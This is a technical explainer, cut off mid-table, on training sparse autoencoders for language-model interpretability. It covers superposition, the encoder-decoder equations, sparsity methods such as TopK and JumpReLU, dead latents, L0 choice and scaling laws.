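# Training and Compressing Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models

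## What a sparse autoencoder is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one in terms that a person may be able to understand. The larger network, called the subject model, is usually a language model. When it processes text, each token (a word or a piece of a word) produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers at every layer, which nobody can interpret just by looking at it. An SAE approximates this list as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large dictionary that it learns in training. Researchers hope that each pattern represents a single thing, such as a city or a coding mistake. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute.

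### Activations and the residual stream

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention blocks move information between tokens and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token on its own. The residual stream connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its length is constant within a model and ranges from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in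 large ones. SAEs can work on other activations too, but the residual stream is the most common choice. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose it for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and therefore takes less compute to work with.

Activations are often hard to interpret one number at a time. In an MLP, each number is the output of a neuron, and some neurons have a clear meaning, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic. Single entries in the residual stream have even less reason to be meaningful, because the architecture doesn't favour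 the coordinate axes. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read and write it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### The superposition hypothesis

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which is still a hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the subject model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes every overlapping direction look slightly active too. If features are rare, few occur together and the interference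 stays tolerable.

This does happen in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones in directions that were not perpendicular, which caused some interference.

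Production language models may do the same, but this is much less certain. Polysemantic neurons aren't enough to show it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron although nothing is in superposition. After training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues called the theory useful in practice but wrote that it "still isn't that tested". Two studies of neurons, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), have since challenged the idea that neurons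 are such poor units.

### The equations

If the hypothesis holds, there is a natural thing to try: look for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. An SAE does this with one hidden layer. Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries and $n$ for the number of hidden units, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder turns $x$ into $n$ coefficients, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

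$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of length $d$. Multiplying it by $x$ gives $n$ dot products, each of which measures how strongly $x$ points along one row. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts these scores, and a negative entry keeps a hidden unit off until the match is strong enough, which helps against interference. The function $\sigma$ makes zeros possible. In the basic version it is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ columns of length $d$, which form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its coefficient and adds up the results. It then adds $b_{\text{dec}}$, a constant baseline, so the dictionary only needs to represent departures from it. Some versions, including the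 one in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), also subtract the baseline from $x$ before encoding. This doesn't change what the network can express, because it is equivalent to using a different $b_{\text{enc}}$.

Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations, while the subject model stays frozen. With $v_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the basic loss is

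$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,\|v_i\|_2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each coefficient, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\|v_i\|_2$, the length of the column, training could reduce the penalty by making the coefficients tiny and the columns very long. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every column.

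This loss rewards accuracy and sparsity but not interpretability, so researchers have to check afterwards whether people can understand the resulting dictionary.

### A dictionary worked by hand

In this example, activations have two entries and the subject model uses three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The SAE has exactly these vectors as both its decoder columns and its encoder rows, and all its biases are zero. It gives the following results for three inputs.

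| Features present | Activation $x$ | Scores $W_{\text{enc}}x$ | After ReLU | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, at strength 5 | (−3, −4) | −3, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 3, 4, −5 | 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| First at 2, third at 5 | (−1, −4) | −1, −4, 3.8 | 0, 0, 3.8 | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 |

In the first two cases, the SAE recovers the right features at the right strengths, even though the space has only two dimensions for three features. It fails in the third case because the first and third directions partly cancel, so the first feature is missing from the code and the third is too weak.

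Changing the first row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ to $(1, -0.75)$ and the third to $(0, -1.25)$ fixes this, and the last input gives exactly 2 and 5. But the first score for the input $(3, 4)$ is then $3 - 3 = 0$, so the second case now fails. Training will settle on the compromise that works best for the combinations that occur most often.

Searching over all possible coefficients separately for each input would get all three right. This is the classical form of the problem, and solving it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently at scale. Bricken and colleagues chose the one-pass encoder because it can handle very large datasets, and because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the subject model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so it seems a fairer test of which features the model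 can read.

### Latents and features

A latent is a hidden unit of an SAE, together with its encoder row and decoder column. The number of latents $n$ is the width of the dictionary, and the ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The toy SAE has a width of 3, an expansion factor of 1.5 and an L0 of 4/3 over the three inputs in the table. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. Their width is 65,536, so the expansion factor is 16. They keep only the largest coefficients, which fixes L0 at 50 or 100. When L0 is 100, about 0.15% of the latents are active on any token.

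A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, whereas a feature is something that the subject model supposedly represents. All the latents can be listed, but there is no list of features to compare them against. Much of the literature blurs this distinction. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call the hidden units "features", while Gao and colleagues call them "latents". The glossary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as something learned by the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". Cunningham and colleagues use one symbol for the network's unknown directions and another for the dictionary's learned directions, and aim for every unknown direction to have a learned one close to it.

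Suppose the toy case has a fourth latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(3, 4)$ now has two perfect reconstructions, which are 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the fourth. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first reconstruction and $5\lambda$ for the second. If the first two features often occur together in this ratio, training can favor the fourth latent, even though the subject model has no fourth feature and the first code is the true one.

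Something similar happens in real dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with the letter S but doesn't fire on the token "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fires instead and also carries the first-letter information. Anyone who relied on the label "starts with S" for the first latent would conclude that the model had missed the S in "short", even though the model can spell the word.

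The number of latents can also overstate the number of features, because several latents may represent one feature. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent for apostrophes before an "s" and others for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", which could be one feature or several. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models SAE training as an allocation problem in which a single feature can take up many latents if its shape requires them. Under that model, the number of latents in a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of features in the subject model. "Feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their work on toy models and committed to none, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

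### From image patches to language models

The idea is older than language models. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), described small patches of nature photographs as sums of a few basis functions, using a loss with the same two parts as above, reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. The 192 learned functions resembled the edge-like patterns that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Their method ran a search for each image, which an SAE replaces with its encoder. In 2023 two groups applied SAEs to small language models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Bricken and colleagues on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with SAE widths from 512 to 131,072. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries of about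 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, for GPT-4. Since then much of the work has gone into open collections. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* does the same for seven Qwen models, nearly all of them base versions, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries, trained on public text, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

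### The price of a latent

Even the largest of these dictionaries appear far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the one layer they studied. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger subject models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

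Each latent adds an encoder row, a decoder column and a bias, which together have 8,193 parameters for Qwen3-8B. A dictionary of 65,536 latents therefore has about 537 million parameters, and one dictionary for each of the model's 36 layers brings the total to 19 billion, more than twice the size of the model itself. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce its collection. Templeton and colleagues expected that using their method to find every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did, and concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

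Someone then has to interpret the resulting dictionary. OpenAI says many of the patterns in its GPT-4 dictionary are still difficult to interpret, so understanding one will often take more than a glance. At one minute per latent and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 280 years to review the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

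## Enforcing sparsity and avoiding dead latents

A dictionary of millions of latents is worth the compute only if few latents are active on any one token and nearly all are active on at least one token. Minimising reconstruction error alone guarantees neither. Researchers have tried several rules for keeping most latents at zero, and they need separate methods to stop latents from becoming permanently inactive.

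### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but this number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it. The basic loss instead uses an L1 penalty, which has a usable gradient. The penalty pushes every active coefficient down at the constant rate $\lambda$, and the ReLU holds the coefficient at zero once the score turns negative. Researchers choose only $\lambda$ in advance. The number of active latents varies from token to token, and its average is known only after training, so reaching a particular L0 usually takes several runs.

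The trouble is that the penalty also pushes down the coefficients that ought to be active. Take a single latent whose decoder column has length 1, and an activation that lies along this column at strength $x$. The loss for a coefficient $f$ is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, the loss is lowest at $f = 0$. With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at $f = 1.8$, where it is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$. At the correct value of 2, the loss is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the coefficient below the correct value, even though the same latent could have reconstructed the activation perfectly.

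This effect, known as shrinkage, occurs in real SAEs. Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents in trained SAEs fixed on each token and re-optimised only the coefficients for reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the coefficients tended to rise, as the formula predicts. But re-optimising them closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without an L1 penalty, so the penalty probably also harms the directions the SAE learns or affects which latents activate.

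### Gated SAEs

A ReLU encoder uses the same bias to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly, though these would be better set separately. Suppose a latent's score is about 5 when its feature is present and about 0.5, because of interference, when it is absent. The ReLU leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Lowering the bias by 1 removes it but also reduces the 5 to 4.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into a gate, which decides whether a latent is active, and a second path, which measures how strongly:

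$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As before, researchers fix $\lambda$, and the number of active latents varies by token.

The gate is a step, so no gradient passes through it. The loss gets around this with two extra terms that use the gate's scores directly:

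$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) + \big\|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}\big(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x))\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The second term is an L1 penalty on the gate's scores. The penalty shrinks the scores, but this does little harm because a score affects the output only through whether it is positive. The third term keeps the penalty from closing the gate for every latent. It measures the error in reconstructing the activation from the scores through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate has to open for latents that help reduce this error.

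Both encoder paths use the same directions, differing only by a scale for each latent, so the gate adds only two parameters per latent. The extra reconstruction raises the compute for a training step by about 50%. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity.

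### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK is a blunter solution. It keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Because there is no sparsity penalty, there is no $\lambda$ to tune and no shrinkage of the kind derived above. Each token activates $k$ latents, and only which latents are active and how strongly they activate vary between tokens. Gradients pass through the $k$ selected coefficients as usual, and the other latents receive no gradient from that token.

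Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK to language-model SAEs, acknowledged that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not optimal. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the $B \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens. This fixes the average number of latents per token at $k$ but lets the number vary between tokens, and the gradients work as they do in TopK. A trained BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest latents were mostly start-of-text markers, which contain little information.

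One drawback is that a token's code now depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest score kept in each batch across batches.

### JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator

JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start and learns a separate one, $\theta_i$, for each latent. A score $z$ above the threshold passes unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero:

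$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The following table applies the rules to three tokens and four latents, with $k = 2$ and, for simplicity, a threshold of 1.5 for every latent.

| Scores | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.8, −1 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| 3.5, 2.5, 2, 0.3 | 3.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 3.5, 2.5, 2, 0 | 3.5, 2.5, 2, 0 |
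| 0.4, 2.2, −1, 0.9 | 0, 2.2, 0, 0.9 | 0, 2.2, 0, 0 | 0, 2.2, 0, 0 |

All three methods agree on the first token, which has exactly two strong scores. On the second, TopK drops a score of 2 because two others are larger, and on the third it keeps a weak 0.9 because it must keep two scores. BatchTopK matches JumpReLU here, but only because of the scores of the other tokens in the batch. If all four scores of the third token were 4, BatchTopK would keep only the 3.5 on the second token, while JumpReLU would still keep three values there.

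Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the actual number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. In the one-latent example, the loss is $x^2$ if the latent is inactive and $\lambda$ if it is active at the correct strength, regardless of what that strength is. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or about 0.63 for $\lambda = 0.4$, and an activation of strength 2 gets a coefficient of exactly 2.

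The difficulty is finding the thresholds by gradient descent. Nudging $\theta_i$ changes nothing on a token unless the latent's score happens to lie right at the threshold, so on any single token the gradient is zero. Over the whole dataset, however, a small increase in $\theta_i$ does silence the latent on the few tokens whose scores were just above it. The loss averaged over all tokens therefore has a gradient:

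$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

$I_i$ is the increase in squared error from setting latent $i$ to zero on a token where its score is at the threshold, $\lambda$ is the penalty this removes, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of scores at the threshold. If $\lambda$ is larger than $I_i$, the gradient is negative and the threshold rises until the two are equal. In the one-latent example, $I_i = \theta^2$, which again gives $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$.

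Training estimates this from a batch using the scores in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. The method is a straight-through estimator, which uses the true function in the forward pass and a substitute derivative in the backward pass. In the simplest version, the derivative of the latent's on/off count with respect to $\theta_i$ is $-1/\varepsilon$ if the score lies in the window and 0 otherwise. For the coefficient itself, it is $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ in the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these substitute gradients over a batch is the same as estimating the formula above with kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method. A very narrow window contains too few scores and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one gives biased estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.001$, after scaling activations to a mean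 squared length of 1.

In this recipe, the penalty affects only the thresholds, and all the other parameters learn only from reconstruction error. In a later version, published in its interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic applies the invented gradients to every parameter. This version also replaces the count with a smooth tanh penalty and adds a small penalty that pushes up latents that fall short of their thresholds.

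### From early comparisons to current practice

In 2024 Gao and colleagues compared the available rules on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. With 32,768 latents, TopK gave better reconstructions at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU, an earlier way of training thresholds, and about matched gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width. A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B and consistently beat gated SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues then found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at all but the lowest L0 they tried.

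Each new rule thus ranked at or near the top in its inventors' own comparison. The evidence against plain ReLU with L1 is solid because several groups found the same thing on different models. The differences among the newer rules are small and depend on the model and the measure, so convenience also matters. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most practitioners avoided JumpReLU because BatchTopK was much easier to train.

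A target for L0 removes part of that inconvenience. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained JumpReLU SAEs with a quadratic penalty around a chosen number of active latents, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^\star} \big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The thresholds rise when too many latents are active and fall when too few are, so researchers can set the average L0 almost as directly as with TopK while the number of active latents still varies between tokens. Most of the targets were between 10 and 150. According to the technical report, the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the gradient equal to that of the linear penalty, $\lambda$, when L0 is twice the target, but the printed formula gives $4\lambda$ at that point, so the constant is worth checking before reuse. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also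 use JumpReLU, with targets of 80 and 160, whereas Qwen-Scope uses TopK.

Google DeepMind added a second penalty for latents that fire too often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents. But 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for eight of the active latents on an average token. A latent's firing frequency is its on/off value averaged over a batch, so the same straight-through estimator can supply the penalty's gradient. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

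None of these rules guarantees that the SAE recovers the true strength of every feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that features can shrink or vanish even without an L1 penalty, unless the true features are extremely sparse. In one example, two features with opposite directions are present at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, leaving 0.2 along that line, and the SAE outputs 0.2 for one feature and 0 for the other. No encoder could recover the original strengths from this activation alone, because superposition in the subject model has already removed that information.

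### Why latents die

A latent is dead if it has not fired over a long stretch of training, often 10 million tokens. Larger dictionaries tend to have a larger share of dead latents. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were alive. In their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in a GPT-2 small SAE with about 2 million latents. Dead latents take up memory, and the encoder still computes their scores on every token. Reconstruction also gets substantially worse because the SAE is effectively much narrower than its nominal width.

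Latents die in two ways. A latent's score may be negative on every input, in which case the ReLU always outputs zero. In a TopK SAE, the score may also be positive but never among the $k$ largest. In both cases the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder row and decoder column receive no gradient. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as a shared bias or the scores of competing latents.

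Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a latent's initial score into a constant part and a varying part. With $w$ for the encoder row and $\mu$ for the mean activation,

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on that entry has a score near 10 and fires on every input, while one that starts with a weight of −0.01 has a score near −10 and never fires. Subtracting the mean first prevents this, usually by initializing the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the centre of the data. On the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

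This affects language models less. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, and their worst cases were protein and vision models. The high share of dead latents in very wide dictionaries for language models probably has more to do with competition among latents. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the setting in which Gao and colleagues saw 90% die, the average latent can fire on only about one token in 65,000. Results from smaller SAEs fit this explanation. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), SAEs with 9,216 latents for the output vectors of a Gemini text-embedding model had an average of 2,713 dead latents at $k = 64$, 1,296 at $k = 128$ and 374 at $k = 256$. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents that were initially active.

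### Transposed initialisation and AuxK

Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to two measures, one of which is initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They set each decoder column to a random unit vector and the matching encoder row to the same direction, with one scale shared by all rows. Training then changes the encoder and decoder independently.

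A small calculation suggests why this helps. Let a latent detect direction $v$ with score $s = v \cdot x$ and write direction $u$, also of length 1. Used alone, it changes the squared error from $\|x\|^2$ to

$$\|x - s u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2s\,(u \cdot x) + s^2 .$$

If $u = v$, the error falls by $s^2$, so the latent is useful from the first training step. If $u$ is an unrelated random direction, $u \cdot x$ is usually close to zero in a high-dimensional space, and the error rises by about $s^2$. The quickest way for training to reduce the error is then to shrink the latent's activation.

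The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents the gradient they otherwise lack. It works as follows:

1. Training keeps track of when each latent last fired and flags it as dead after 10 million tokens of silence.
2. The SAE reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves a residual error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the flagged latents, AuxK selects those with the highest scores on this token, typically 512 of them, and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that residual.
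4. The total loss becomes $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32.

This trains dead latents to represent what the other latents miss. Once their scores are high enough to be selected, they rejoin the main reconstruction. The low weight keeps the auxiliary task from dominating training, and the task adds only about 10% more compute because the encoder has already calculated all the scores.

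With both measures, 7% of the latents were dead in OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. At a much smaller scale, in *Explanations that Transfer*, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents at $k = 64$ from 2,713 to 38. Its forerunner, ghost grads, was less consistent. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that it improved results a lot for one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

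AuxK cannot revive every latent, because it applies a ReLU before decoding, so a latent whose score is always negative gets no gradient from it either. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly prevents further deaths by keeping weakly positive scores from falling below zero. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, it left about 25% of latents dead, while subtracting the mean left almost none. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic activations, found that dead latents also increased at a very low L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss. The increase was largest in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to avoid being counted as dead.

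### Setting L0 too low or too high

Lowering L0 gives simpler codes but worse reconstructions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong value also corrupts the latents themselves. They built synthetic activations from five features, with two present on average, and made one feature tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature's direction. When they made the features tend to exclude each other instead, the latents absorbed a negative amount of that direction.

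The loss rewards this because blending in a feature that is probably present reduces the average error when a latent slot is missing. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. This weakens the comparisons between sparsity rules above, which mostly rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, because at low L0 an SAE with a worse dictionary may score better.

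Too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, because the SAE can activate more latents than it needs and many different codes reconstruct the input equally well. In the synthetic tests, many latents stayed correct when L0 was too high, whereas too low an L0 damaged every latent.

Real models have no known true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and tested how well a few latents could predict labels for text. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 on both models, and they conclude that most SAEs in use, which often have an L0 below 100, are too sparse. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from two small models and one kind of test. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 improved the prediction of labels up to a point but made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns. There may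 also be no single right L0, because at an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough.

It also matters whether L0 starts too high or too low. In the synthetic tests with a true L0 of 11, SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. Google DeepMind's schedule raises the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over 50,000 steps, so L0 starts high and comes down, which is the safer direction.

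## What changes as the dictionary grows

At a given L0, a wider dictionary nearly always reconstructs activations better. The extra latents may represent features that a smaller dictionary missed, or they may only split features it already had. Reconstruction error can fall in both cases, so lower error alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Error at a fixed budget and at convergence

Gao and colleagues divide the squared reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the mean. They measure how FVU falls with compute and with width.

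$L(C)$ is the lowest error achievable with a compute budget $C$. Researchers find it by training SAEs of many widths for different lengths of time and keeping the best one at each budget, even if it was still improving when training stopped. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length of their 34-million-latent SAE this way. In their runs, the training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps.

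$L(N)$ is the error of an SAE with $N$ latents trained until it stops improving. Gao and colleagues think $L(C)$, the lowest error reachable with compute $C$, is arguably the wrong target for SAEs. People usually want only predictions from a language model, so the best way to train one is to reach a low loss with as little compute as possible. From an SAE they want the latents, and a low error is at most a sign that the latents are good. Training to convergence takes a lot of compute, though, so in practice Gao and colleagues would stop somewhere between the compute-optimal point and convergence.

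Even at convergence, error is a poor way to compare dictionaries of different widths. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 522 bits in a dictionary of $2^{20}$ latents and about 650 bits in one of $2^{24}$. At the same L0, the wider SAE can therefore pass 128 more bits about each activation to its decoder, which makes low error easier to reach even if its latents are no better. In the extreme case, an SAE with enough latents to cover every direction could reconstruct any activation with one active latent, but we would learn nothing from it.

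Comparisons across widths are also harder to interpret because wider SAEs may be less fully trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, all trained on 300 million tokens. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 cuts the squared error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 cuts it by only about 5%. The smaller improvement could mean that there was little left to gain or that the widest SAEs needed more training, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

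Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number grows as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about 6 times as many tokens. Compute per token also grows with width, so total training compute rises about 97-fold. If $k$ stays the same, the average latent receives a gradient on only 38% as many tokens as before. This trend has to break eventually, or the amount of training per latent would approach zero. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of data required will grow in proportion to the number of features.

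### The joint scaling law

For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula for the error as a function of width and sparsity:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\, k^{\beta_k}\, n^{\beta_n + \gamma \log k} + e^{\zeta}\, k^{\eta}$$

Here $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second is the irreducible loss, which doesn't depend on $n$ at all. The fit has six constants:

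| Constant | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Overall size of the first term | −0.50 |
| $\beta_k$ | Effect of sparsity on the first term | 0.26 |
| $\beta_n$ | Effect of width on the first term | −0.017 |
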